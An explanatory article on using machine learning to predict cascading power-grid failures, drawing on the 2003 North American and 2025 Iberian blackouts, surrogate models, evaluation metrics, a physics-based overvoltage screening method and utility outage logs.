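# Machine-learning tools for predicting cascading failures in power grids and the networks tied to them

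## How cascading failures spread and what a predictor is asked to do

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence of outages in which each loss changes conditions so that more equipment fails or disconnects. Most very large blackouts develop this way. On 14 August 2003, a few line outages in northern Ohio grew in a little over an hour into a blackout that cut off tens of millions of people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Engineers have long used simulations to study cascades. More recently, researchers have trained machine-learning models to do some of this work faster and to look for warning signs in grid measurements. Judging what these models can do requires some understanding of how cascades spread and of the different tasks called prediction.

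### Why one loss loads the rest

A grid model consists of buses and branches. A bus is a junction, typically a substation, and a branch is a line or transformer joining two buses. Operators set the output of the generators, but they cannot choose which branches the power flows through without control devices that are too expensive for general use. Power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition a path offers to alternating current, so a path with twice the impedance of another carries half as much power. When a branch disconnects, the power it carried shifts immediately to the remaining branches.

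Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 240 MW from a power station to a city, so that each carries 80 MW. If one fails and the city still draws 240 MW, the other two must carry 120 MW each. Both then trip, meaning that protection equipment disconnects them automatically, and the city loses its whole supply even though only one line was faulty. If the city draws 180 MW instead, each line starts with 60 MW, the loss of one leaves 90 MW on each of the others, and the supply holds. A second loss would put all 180 MW on the last line, which would trip. In general, *n* identical lines of rating *c* carrying a total of *P* survive the loss of *k* lines only if *P*/(*n* − *k*) ≤ *c*. The three lines can therefore carry 300 MW when all of them work, but only 200 MW if they have to survive the loss of one.

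The same arithmetic makes the outcome hard to forecast. After a single loss, the city keeps all its power if the load is 199 MW but loses all of it if the load is 201 MW, so a small error in the estimated load or rating can reverse the prediction.

Real lines trip less abruptly than this. Current heats the conductor, which expands and sags, and if it comes close enough to a tree, a short circuit follows and the line trips. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report on the 2003 event, mentions one Ohio line that carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rated load for 20 minutes before it tripped. The delay depends on wind, loading, tension and the clearance under every span, and the investigators thought it impossible to predict exactly, even with sophisticated modelling. The first lines to trip that afternoon had touched untrimmed trees while loaded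 well within their ratings, so calculating overloads would not have identified them.

Lines can also trip without touching anything. A relay is a device that measures current, voltage or frequency and triggers a trip when the measurement passes a set limit. The most common kind on transmission lines, the impedance relay, divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so a low result normally indicates a fault. The relay acts without delay on faults in the nearest 80 per cent of its line, and after a short delay on faults near the far end. It also has a backup setting, "zone 3", which reaches well beyond the line and waits a second or two so that nearer relays can act first. But a badly overloaded line in an area of weak voltage also produces a low result. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line in Ohio tripped on zone 3 with no fault present, and in the next five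 minutes thirteen other important lines tripped on zone 3 settings or on others set to act like them. All these relays operated as set. The Task Force concluded that they greatly widened and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. Without them the lines might have stayed in service, overloaded, for another 20 to 30 minutes, and operators might have used that time to disconnect some customers and save the rest.

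### The N-1 rule

Operators run grids with a margin because lines fail. The N-1 rule requires that the grid survive the loss of any single component. The European Union's regulation on transmission system operation states the rule in terms of contingencies, which are assumed losses of one or more components that engineers study in advance. After a contingency, the elements still in operation must handle the new situation without exceeding security limits. The three-line corridor meets the rule at 180 MW but not at 240 MW. A real loss may use up the margin, and the North American policy in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to restore it.

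The protection covers only some losses. The European regulation defines an "ordinary" contingency as the loss of a single branch or a single injection of power. Several losses with a common cause, such as one lightning strike on a tower that carries two lines, are "exceptional". Several simultaneous losses with no common cause are "out-of-range", as is a loss of generation larger than operators' reserves are sized to cover. Operators test compliance by simulating a list of contingencies, and no list contains every combination of unrelated losses. The rule also doesn't cover a second loss that comes before the half-hour is up.

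The check also depends on the data it uses. In 2003 FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, used an emergency limit of 1,310 MVA for the Sammis–Star line, while a neighbouring utility and the regional coordinators used 1,076 MVA. MVA is a unit that combines the power that does useful work with the reactive power described below.

In *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools*, Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2016), a working group of the engineers' association IEEE, infer that most historical cascades began with several outages in combination, because operators generally keep grids N-1 secure, meaning able to withstand the loss of any single component. A predictor that handled only single losses would mostly analyze cases that the N-1 rule already covers.

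### Slow cascades and fast ones

Cascades of overloads take minutes to hours. After each trip, the flows settle into a new pattern, the remaining lines heat up, and eventually another one trips. The Ohio outages began at 15:05, and the Sammis–Star line tripped an hour later. The system then stayed steady for three minutes until it lost the next major line. After 16:10:36 the cascade sped up, with thousands of separate events in under three minutes, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline.

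Fast cascades spread through disturbances in frequency, voltage or synchronism. Frequency disturbances are the simplest. Generation has to match demand at every moment, and when it falls short, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe). Generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Relays can halt the drop in frequency by shedding load, which means cutting off blocks of customers. Around Cleveland, they shed about 1,750 MW in eleven seconds, which was too little to stop the decline.

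Voltage depends on reactive power (measured in MVAr), the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Reactive power does not travel far over heavily loaded lines, so each area needs its own supply. If an area runs short, its voltage falls, which makes its capacitors supply less reactive power and lowers the voltage further. Excessive voltage can also cause a cascade, as in the Iberian blackout of 2025, when it disconnected one generator after another. The peninsula separated from its neighbours' grids only 24 seconds after the first large trip, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

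Synchronism means that all the generators in a connected grid turn in step. When the links between two regions weaken, their generators can fall out of step, and power then surges back and forth between them. During the 2003 blackout, the flow between Ontario and Michigan went from 3,700 MW westward to 2,100 MW eastward in little more than a second. A model that includes only overloads could in principle reproduce the first hour of the cascade, but little of the last three minutes.

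### The networks tied to the grid

Some cascades spread beyond the grid. *Cyber-physical cascading failure and resilience of power grid* (Islam, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the power and communications networks depend on each other. Sensors at substations send measurements through routers to a control centre, which sends commands back the same way, and the sensors and routers run on electricity. A power failure can therefore shut down a router and disconnect others that rely on it. A power station that the control centre can no longer monitor or command may then fail too. The failure spreads between the networks through the loss of a service, not through a transfer of load as between parallel lines.

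Backup batteries weaken the loop, so some models make the grid depend on communications but not communications on the grid. Transport is also tied to both networks. Electric trains and traffic signals need power, railway control needs telecommunications, and repair crews need passable roads to reach a damaged substation or phone mast. Abraham (2003), in *Remarks by Secretary of Energy Spencer Abraham*, listed disrupted communications among the effects of the 2003 blackout. Observing such effects does not show that they fed back into the grid and enlarged the blackout. The best-known theory of coupled networks, built around the Italian blackout of 2003, is open to dispute on this point.

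### Why nobody simulates everything

A cascade simulator is a program that carries out the three-line calculation for a whole grid. It removes the components that fail first, computes the new flows or voltages, applies relay rules to find what trips next, and repeats until nothing more trips. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) describes a typical way to produce training data with such a program. The program scales customer demand at random and solves for the state of the grid before any outage. It then picks several branches to fail, favouring heavily loaded ones, and keeps only cases where at least one surviving branch has at least a minimum level of stress. Overloaded branches trip in rounds, and buses fail if their voltage drops below 80 per cent of nominal. Finally, the program records the demand not served, which is the share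 of customer load that the cascade has cut off.

Simulators differ widely in how much physics they include. Many use the "DC" approximation, which despite its name is a simplified calculation for alternating-current grids. It is fast, and accurate as long as voltages differ little across the grid. Islam and colleagues point out that it becomes inaccurate under heavy loading, which is when cascades happen. Dynamic simulators track the generators over time and capture more of the fast mechanisms, but they require more computation. The investigators of the 2003 blackout advanced their model in steps of a quarter of a cycle, so each second of the blackout took 240 calculations. By the time they finished their report, they had matched the model to the records up to 16:10:40, four seconds into the fastest phase.

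Then there is the number of cases. The IEEE 118-bus system, a standard small test grid, has 186 branches:

| Branches lost together | Calculation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 186 | 186 |
| Two | 186 × 185 / 2 | 17,205 |
| Three | 186 × 185 × 184 / 6 | 1,055,240 |

At one second per simulation, the triple outages alone would take twelve days to run for a single pattern of demand and generation, and in a real grid that pattern changes all day. A grid with 50,000 branches has about 1.25 billion pairs of branches. One study that Bialek and colleagues describe used a model of the eastern North American grid with roughly 50,000 buses and examined 250 single contingencies and about 31,000 multiple ones. These were a very small fraction of the possible combinations, but they included potential starting points for cascades that the utilities involved had not known about.

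A surrogate is a model trained to reproduce a simulator's output with much less computation, which makes it appealing for this task. It can be at best as accurate as the simulator it was trained on, and cascade simulators are hard to check. Bialek and colleagues report a comparison, on the Italian transmission grid, between a cascade simulator and a detailed dynamic model. The two agreed well in the early stages, when slow overloads dominated, but poorly in the later ones. Bialek and colleagues think requiring an exact match with a real blackout would be too strict, because cascades depend so heavily on thresholds that the same grid may behave differently on successive days. They suggest also comparing statistics, such as the distribution of blackout sizes. Very large blackouts are more common in the historical record than conventional risk calculations imply, so a simulator that never produces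 them is incomplete.

### Five tasks

"Predicting a cascade" can mean at least five things, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at another.

Forecasting a trigger means estimating the chance of an event that could start a cascade, such as a storm or a tree contact, before anything has failed. In Ohio, this would have required data about vegetation more than about electricity. Detecting a precursor means finding signs in live measurements that the grid has moved closer to failure, such as oscillations that die away more slowly than usual.

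Contingency ranking sorts hypothetical outages by the damage they would do under present conditions. On 14 August, after the Hanna–Juniper line tripped, operators needed to know whether losing a second line, Star–South Canton, would push the system outside its limits. A FirstEnergy executive told investigators that the company had the tools to work this out but did not appear to have used them, a lapse that better software would not have fixed.

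Predicting the course of a cascade that has begun means estimating how large or how quickly it will grow, or which components will fail next. Advising an action means choosing a remedy: changing generator output (redispatch), shedding load, or deliberately splitting the grid into islands that can each balance their own supply and demand. Advising an action is harder than the other tasks. Even if a model correctly predicts that line B will trip after line A, relieving B may not stop the cascade, because the power has to flow elsewhere. The model may never have been trained on what happens then.

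Sami and Naeini (2023), in *Machine Learning Applications in Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Systems*, sorted the research by the phase of the cascade it addresses. They found work on identifying vulnerable components in normal operation and work on the slow phase after the first disturbances, including a classifier that marks a situation as urgent, relatively urgent or non-urgent according to how soon the rapid phase is likely to start. Their classification contains no machine-learning studies of the rapid phase itself. The gap is understandable because redispatch can take several minutes, so a forecast that reaches an operator during the rapid phase arrives too late to use, and only automatic equipment can act on it. Automatic load shedding on low voltage needs a relay setting but no forecast, and the Task Force thought it might have cut enough demand in north-east Ohio by 16:09:06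 to reduce or prevent the overloads that spread the cascade.

### How a model learns, and how to read its score

A learned model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training runs the formula on examples whose outcomes are known and changes the numbers to reduce the error. Test data are examples kept out of training to check whether the model has learned something general or only memorised the training examples.

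*Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention* (2026) describes a model trained on up to 30,000 simulated cascades for each of three European grids as of 2013, and tested on 1,000 separate cascades for each of six grids as of 2019. Each line in a cascade is labeled 0 if it stayed in service, 1 if it was among the first to fail, and otherwise with the number of the later round in which it tripped (2 or more). Some test grids are much harder than others, since an average cascade lasts 2.6 rounds on the Swiss grid and 16 on the French. The test cascades are new to the model, but they come from the same simulator as the training cascades, so a high score shows that the model agrees with the simulator but doesn't show whether the simulator matches the real grids.

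Many of these models are graph neural networks, in which each node of a network repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours. A node may stand for a bus or for a line. If it stands for a bus, it might begin with that bus's voltage and the power entering or leaving there, while each branch carries its flow and its loading as a percentage of its rating. One round of updating has the form

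*h*ᵥ ← *f*( *h*ᵥ , Σ *g*(*h*ᵤ , *e*ᵤᵥ) )

where *h*ᵥ is the state of node *v*, the sum runs over its neighbours *u*, and *e*ᵤᵥ describes the connection between them. Training determines the functions *f* and *g*. Because every node uses the same two functions, the model can run on a grid of a different size or shape, which an ordinary neural network with a fixed list of inputs cannot do. There is a catch. After four rounds a node has received information only from nodes at most four steps away, whereas the loss of a line can shift power onto a parallel route much further off. Designers can add rounds or long-range connections, but a picture of failure passing from neighbour to neighbour, natural enough for an epidemic, fits a power grid badly.

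Simple accuracy is nearly useless as a score when cascades are rare. If 20 of 1,000 situations lead to a cascade and a model raises 30 alarms, 15 of them correct, it makes 20 mistakes (15 false alarms and 5 missed cascades), so its accuracy is 98 per cent. A model that never raised an alarm would miss all 20 cascades and have the same accuracy.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent. Recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60, and it stays low if either is low. Most models produce a number between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cascades but usually brings more false alarms. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, summarises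 this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guessed at random would score about 0.02 in this example, the share of situations that lead to a cascade.

Precision also depends on how common cascades are in the test data, and researchers often raise the share of cascades in their data because a realistic sample would contain so few. If half the situations in the test set lead to a cascade, the same model's precision rises from 50 to 98 per cent, with no change in its recall or rate of false alarms. An operator who installed the model because of the 98 per cent figure would find that half its alarms were false.

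## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours, and trains, traffic signals and telephones also failed. ENTSO-E appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, whose 472-page final report came out in March 2026. Few blackouts have such a detailed public record, so this one is a good case for asking what a predictor could have detected, and how early. It is also a hard case, because the major blackouts of 2003 spread mainly as lines tripped, whereas ENTSO-E describes this one as continental Europe's first in which generators disconnected one after another while voltage rose.

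### Where the excess voltage came from

A transmission line both produces reactive power, which raises the voltage around it, and absorbs it, which lowers the voltage. Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* (2026) that the amount a line produces depends on its voltage and stays roughly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers the voltage, and a lightly loaded one raises it. When many lines are lightly loaded, something else has to absorb the surplus reactive power.

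In southern Spain, wind and solar plants absorbed most of the reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2026) cites the panel's figures for the moments before the final rise in voltage. The renewable plants were absorbing 2,300 MVAr, shunt reactors (large coils that operators connect to the grid to lower its voltage) 1,300 MVAr, and conventional power stations only 74 MVAr.

The renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, as Spanish rules then required, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to the active power they generated. When they generated less, they also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. Conventional stations can adjust their reactive power quickly, but Bialek counts only ten that were doing so to control voltage, fewer than usual. Voltage control works only locally,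 and most of these stations were in the centre and north. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond and set no penalty for falling short.

One more unit, in Andalusia, had become unavailable the evening before. According to the panel's slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, brought in a replacement overnight. In the morning, it concluded from its security assessments that it did not need one for the rest of the day.

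Voltage also had little room to rise. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV for short periods. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* notes that Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some power plants could therefore be entitled to disconnect while the grid was still within its voltage limits.

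### Oscillations and their cure

From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillated at 0.63 Hz. The panel traced the oscillation to power-electronic converters in southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a single solar plant. A slower oscillation, at about 0.2 Hz, followed from 12:19 to 12:22. This was a known pattern in which Iberia swings against the eastern end of the European grid.

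Following an agreed protocol, Spanish and French operators switched extra lines into service to tie the grid together more tightly, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that these steps raised the damping ratio, a measure of how fast an oscillation dies away, from near zero to about 6 per cent for the faster oscillation and about 4 per cent for the slower. At 6 per cent, each swing is roughly 30 per cent smaller than the one before.

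The same measures also raised the voltage. Each additional line produced reactive power and reduced the current in neighbouring lines, which then absorbed less reactive power. Lower exports reduced the load on the lines further. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage dipped during the oscillations, and had not reconnected all of them. By 12:32 voltages were below 420 kV and the oscillations had subsided, so a detector that tracked only damping would have indicated that the grid was recovering.

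### The last 84 seconds

At 12:32:00 voltages began to climb at many points. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha estimate the effect on reactive power by assuming a power factor of 0.98. The power factor is the cosine of an angle whose tangent gives the ratio of reactive to active power, so

500 MW × tan(arccos 0.98) = 500 × 0.203 ≈ 100 MVAr.

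The loss of the 500 MW also removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. Meanwhile, smaller wind and solar units cut or lost 208 MW, and the net demand of the distribution networks rose by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems tripped on high voltage.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped. The plants behind it had been generating 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr, so the trip removed more absorption than the 500 MW reduction had. At 12:33:16 plants near Badajoz tripped, removing 727 MW of generation and another 202 MVAr of absorption. Another 928 MW of wind and solar power, spread over five provinces, tripped within the next two seconds. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at the plants still running, and those that reached their relay settings tripped too. The lines that had carried the lost power now carried less, which raised the voltage further.

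After losing some 2.5 GW of generation, Iberia began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19. Automatic relays disconnected customers, as they should when frequency drops. This helped the frequency but raised the voltage further, because customers absorb reactive power and disconnecting them also unloads the lines. More generators then tripped. Load shedding, which might have stopped the Ohio cascade of 2003, made this one worse. The alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21, and the direct-current link stopped three seconds later. The panel's simulations indicate that extra inertia, the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

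### What was visible, and when

A warning's usefulness depends on how much time it leaves, so the table shows the time remaining before 12:33:21, when Iberia lost its alternating-current connection to France.

| Time | What the grid showed | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | First marked swings in voltage, within the normal range | 2 hours |
| 12:03 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz | 30 minutes |
| 12:19 | Oscillation at 0.2 Hz | 14 minutes |
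| 12:32:00 | Voltage rising at many points | 81 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | Granada trip | 24 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz trips | 5 seconds |

An oscillation detector, learned or otherwise, would have added little at 12:03, since the operators saw the oscillations and acted on them, but they had no warning about the side effect of their response. Such a warning would probably have been most useful in the ten minutes after 12:22. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected, according to ENTSO-E, so operators could still have connected more, and the panel's simulations show that larger reactive margins could have prevented the cascade. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, after the voltage began to climb, when only automatic equipment could have held it down.

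European operators grade incidents on a common scale. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) reprints the part of the final report that lists which of the scale's criteria the event met. None of the oscillations met any of them, and even the overvoltage did not qualify, because voltage stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30. A model trained on incidents labelled by this scale would have learned to treat the half-hour before 12:32 as normal operation.

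The trigger was perhaps easier to forecast. Albustami and Taha note that the drop in renewable output came near a boundary between market schedules, when plants often change their output together, and schedules are known in advance. But the drop of 500 MW was only 2 per cent of Spanish demand at the time. It did harm because the grid had so little margin, and a forecast of it would have helped only someone who already knew the margin was small. Albustami and Taha similarly think that the exact path of the blackout would have been hard to predict, but most of the weaknesses behind it were observable beforehand.

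### A screening method without machine learning

Albustami and Taha built a tool that finds those weaknesses during operation. It ranks contingencies using equations for the grid and its controls, without any training. Because it targets exactly this kind of cascade, it is the baseline a learned tool would have to beat.

For every plant *i*, the method starts with the margin *hᵢ*, the difference between the voltage at which the plant's overvoltage relay acts and the voltage the relay measures now. It then takes a list of possible events, such as a plant trip, a fall in output or the switching of a line, and computes how far each would raise the voltage at every relay over the next second or so. That interval is long enough for relays and fast controls to act and too short for manual switching. Dividing the rise by the margin gives a score:

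*Kᵢⱼ* = (rise at plant *i* after event *j*) / *hᵢ*

At a score of 1, the voltage reaches the relay's setting. To follow a cascade, the method adds up each remaining plant's scores from all the plants that have tripped so far. It counts the plant as tripped if the total reaches 1, and repeats this until no more plants trip. Suppose the loss of plant A uses up 110 per cent of B's margin and 70 per cent of C's, so that only B trips. If the loss of B uses another 40 per cent of C's margin, C's total reaches 110 per cent and it trips too.

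The sum is conservative because it treats voltage peaks that occur at different moments as simultaneous. For relays that trip after a delay, the method also checks whether the voltage stays high long enough to trip them. It certifies a plant as safe only if the plant's score stays below 0.95. If the data cannot establish that a plant has any margin, it returns "insufficient data".

For the main test, Albustami and Taha used four standard grid models, the largest of which was a 2,224-bus model of Great Britain. They cut demand to 60 per cent, added renewable plants at a fixed power factor, and set most of the plants close to their trip voltages. They then ran 185 events through both the method and a detailed dynamic simulation. An event counted as dangerous if it tripped at least one more plant within a second.

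The simulation found 55 dangerous events, and the method flagged all of them along with 5 safe ones. It correctly certified 122 events as harmless and neither flagged nor certified another 3, which were safe. Recall was 100 per cent and precision 92 per cent. Screening all the events for one grid took between 0.4 and 71 seconds, 9 to 42 times faster than the simulations.

The precision partly reflects the test set, in which almost a third of the events were dangerous because Albustami and Taha had set the grids up to be fragile. The method flagged about 4 per cent of the safe events. If that rate held on a grid where only 2 events in 100 were dangerous, about a third of the method's alarms would be correct.

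It was also much better at predicting whether a cascade would start than how far it would spread. In every dangerous event, it correctly predicted which plant would trip first, and the time of that trip to within 45 milliseconds. Over the whole cascade, it predicted 636 plant trips within the window, of which 372 (58 per cent) also occurred in the simulation. Nearly all the false predictions were in the later rounds. A learned model might predict those rounds better, since it could be trained on complete cascades instead of adding up separate effects.

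The method can also recommend fast controls. For the 60 events that brought at least one plant to its trip setting, Albustami and Taha used it to search for a combination of controls that would keep every plant below that setting. It found one for 34 events, and in the simulations those controls prevented all further trips within the one-second window, although six of the cases on the British model cascaded afterwards. In most of the other 26 events, the voltage jumped past the setting at the instant of the event. Even the fastest device needs about 20 milliseconds to start responding, so only action taken before the event could have helped.

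### An imitation of the Iberian grid

To test the method on a blackout like the real one, Albustami and Taha modified a synthetic 2,000-bus grid. Their first version did not collapse in any of 57 simulations, even after they imitated the countermeasures against the oscillations. They then changed ten features to make the grid more like Spain's. For example, they kept fewer conventional units running, weakened the links to neighbouring areas, added rooftop solar that trips on high voltage, and created a surplus of reactive power.

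In this stressed version, a 708 MW fall in renewable output over 48 seconds caused the area to collapse. The first plant tripped after 15.2 seconds, 14 more followed in less than two seconds, and the area separated from the rest of the grid at 19.2 seconds. When the plants instead adjusted their reactive power in response to voltage, none of them tripped. When the reactive absorption of tripped plants stayed in place, the initial cascade stopped after five plants, though the area still separated much later, after a growing oscillation. These results are good evidence, at least within the model, for the feedback described above.

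Albustami and Taha concede four differences from the real event:

- Voltage rose more slowly, by about 10 kV in 48 seconds, against 16 to 17 kV in about a minute at Granada. The panel's own static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of that rise.
- A plant they named Seville tripped first, where in reality it was Granada.
- The area had stronger links to its neighbours than Iberia has to France, so its slow oscillation ran at 0.47 Hz and not 0.2 Hz.
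- The model lost generation faster, 2,870 MW within 1.8 seconds of the first trip.

The method flagged the fall in output as dangerous before it happened, but it also flagged 45 of the 73 other events on its list. An operator who saw that result would have had a useful warning that the grid was fragile, but would not have known which event to expect. In the simulations that ran to completion, the method flagged all 33 dangerous events and 11 safe ones.

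The screening took 220 seconds on one processor core, so it could have run about twice in the ten minutes after the second oscillation. A learned surrogate would be faster and could repeat the check after each switching action. Running the screening's calculations for different events in parallel would reduce that advantage.

Albustami and Taha checked their method against simulations of the same grid models it used, and they acknowledge that it still needs to be compared with field measurements. They also had the final report when they wrote the Iberian test, so they knew which mechanism to look for. The method would not have screened an event that nobody had put on the list.

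### The voltage that control rooms do not see

When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The relay that tripped it was on the 220 kV side, where it measured an overvoltage. The ratio between the two voltages depends on the transformer's tap, an adjustable connection on its winding. The tap at Granada was fixed in a position that made the voltage on the 220 kV side higher, relative to its nominal value, than the voltage on the 400 kV side.

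Engineers express such voltages "per unit", as multiples of the nominal value. If the transmission voltage is *V* and the tap ratio is *n*, the relay measures roughly *V*/*n*. With a transmission voltage of 1.03 and a ratio that could lie anywhere between 0.90 and 1.10, the relay could be measuring anything from 0.94 to 1.14. If it trips at 1.10, the plant may be safe or already past its limit. Most plants in the tests had margins of only 0.008 to 0.04, far smaller than this uncertainty.

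Albustami and Taha repeated their 185-event screening with different amounts of information about the plants:

| What the operator knows | Plants with insufficient data | Events certified safe |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage measured at the plant | 0% | 110 |
| Tap position, and the plant's active and reactive power | 0% | 61 |
| Tap position only | 79% | 0 |
| Transmission-side measurements only | 98% | 0 |

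The figure in the first row is lower than the earlier 122 because it allows for a small measurement error. The last row matters most for machine learning because control rooms have more transmission-side measurements than any other kind, and a learned model would most likely be given these. Two grids can have identical transmission voltages and flows but different taps and relay settings at their plants, so that only one of them cascades. A model given the same inputs for both must return the same answer, and making it larger or training it longer would not change this.

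A learned model could still estimate a probability when the method returns "insufficient data", which means that the method cannot guarantee safety. If a plant had tripped several times at around 418 kV, for instance, a model might learn its effective limit without knowing the tap. But it would need records of those trips, and such records are scarce. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not find out why some units tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. Some trips happened in parts of the system that the grid operator could not fully observe, and the panel warned that its list of events might be incomplete.

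The amount of generation lost is uncertain. The panel could attribute about 930 MW to the trips after Badajoz, but the change in frequency implied more than 1,100 MW, and Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) gives about 1,170 MW. Rooftop solar is even harder to track because neither the transmission operator nor the local network companies monitored most systems below 1 MW. The panel's information about how these systems behaved comes largely from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. A model trained on the public record of 28 April would therefore learn from labels that are partly estimates.

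### Why a model trained on overloads would miss this cascade

Many learned predictors train on simulated cascades of overloads, in which lighter loading is almost always safer. In Spain, the countermeasures reduced the loading on the lines but brought the grid closer to collapse. A model trained only on overloads would probably have rated the grid safer at 12:30 than at 12:15.

The problem is worse when the simulator uses the DC approximation, which leaves out reactive power and assumes every voltage is at its nominal value. Voltage, which drove the Iberian cascade, is then missing from both the inputs and the outputs. A model that predicts only which lines will trip next also cannot represent a solar plant disconnecting while the lines around it are carrying about half their capacity.

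A model can learn a mechanism only if its training cascades contain it, so adding voltages to the inputs would not be enough. The simulator would also have to include overvoltage relays and their delays, fixed power factors, transformer taps and small solar units. Such details strongly affected the results of Albustami and Taha's experiments. When they removed the plants' overvoltage relays, no plant tripped, though rooftop solar still did and the area separated more than a minute later. Their code is public, so researchers could use it to generate training data.

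Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that a separate ENTSO-E panel had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

### Remedies that need no forecast

Most of the panel's recommendations would make prediction less necessary. The panel wants renewable plants to respond to voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor, shunt reactors to switch automatically, and Spain to keep to the 420 kV limit. It also asks for smoother changes in output, relay settings that match the rules, small solar units that can stay connected during brief overvoltages, and defence plans that react to voltage as well as frequency. Existing technology can do all of this. In Albustami and Taha's simulated version of the blackout, having renewable plants respond to voltage was enough on its own to prevent every plant trip.

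Bialek reports that Red Eléctrica has started authorising renewable plants to control voltage. The company has also proposed spending another 607 million euros on controlling voltage and oscillations. However, Monforte's *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas* (2026) reports that the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, criticised the company for not carrying out investments it had already planned. The panel did not assign blame, and Red Eléctrica maintains that it "did not fail", in a statement quoted in Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The CNMC has nonetheless opened proceedings for "very serious" infringements against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, among others, and by 3 December 2026 had calculated the first fines for lesser infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas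 las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

Other recommendations would give a predictor better data. The panel asks operators to make their reactive margins visible in real time and to develop indicators that show when a grid is at risk of a rapid change in voltage. It asks companies to supply standardised data within 24 hours of a major event. It also asks operators to investigate every unexpected generator trip in normal operation. These investigations would reveal wrong relay settings plant by plant and, over the years, build the record of plant behaviour that was missing in April 2025.

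## A model learned from real line outages in the American Northwest

The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout had few records of how individual power plants trip, but records of transmission line outages are much better. North American utilities routinely log the time of each line outage to the nearest minute, and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, publishes its log. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (Zhou, Dobson and colleagues, 2019) uses fourteen years of this log, starting in 1999, to model how one outage follows another. Other researchers have since used the same records to study electricity, road and mobile networks together.

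Unlike a set of simulated cascades, the outage log reflects every mechanism at work in those years, including storms and faulty relays, even if no one can simulate it. But it contains very few large cascades.

### From a list of outages to cascades

The log records which lines went out and when, but not which outages belong to the same cascade. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) groups them by timing alone. An outage starts a new cascade if it comes an hour or more after the previous one, because operators can usually complete their response within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation, a set of outages that the method treats as simultaneous. Relays and automatic reconnection normally finish operating within that minute.

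Suppose line A trips at 14:02 and lines B and C trip at 14:20. Line B then returns to service and trips again at 16:05. The first three outages form one cascade, with A as the first generation and B and C as the second. The last outage starts a new cascade because it comes 105 minutes after the previous two.

This rule groups the 10,942 automatic outages in the Bonneville log into 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent of which stop after one generation. Zhou and colleagues left out repeated outages of the same line within a cascade, which left 9,741 outages. By their count, 13 per cent of cascades go beyond the first generation.

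Timing is weak evidence of cause, because unrelated lines sometimes trip in the same hour. Dobson and colleagues estimate that such coincidences make up 6 per cent of the outages that follow the first one in a cascade. When they gave all the outages random times and grouped them again, the average number of further outages per outage fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so most of the clustering in the log is not due to chance.

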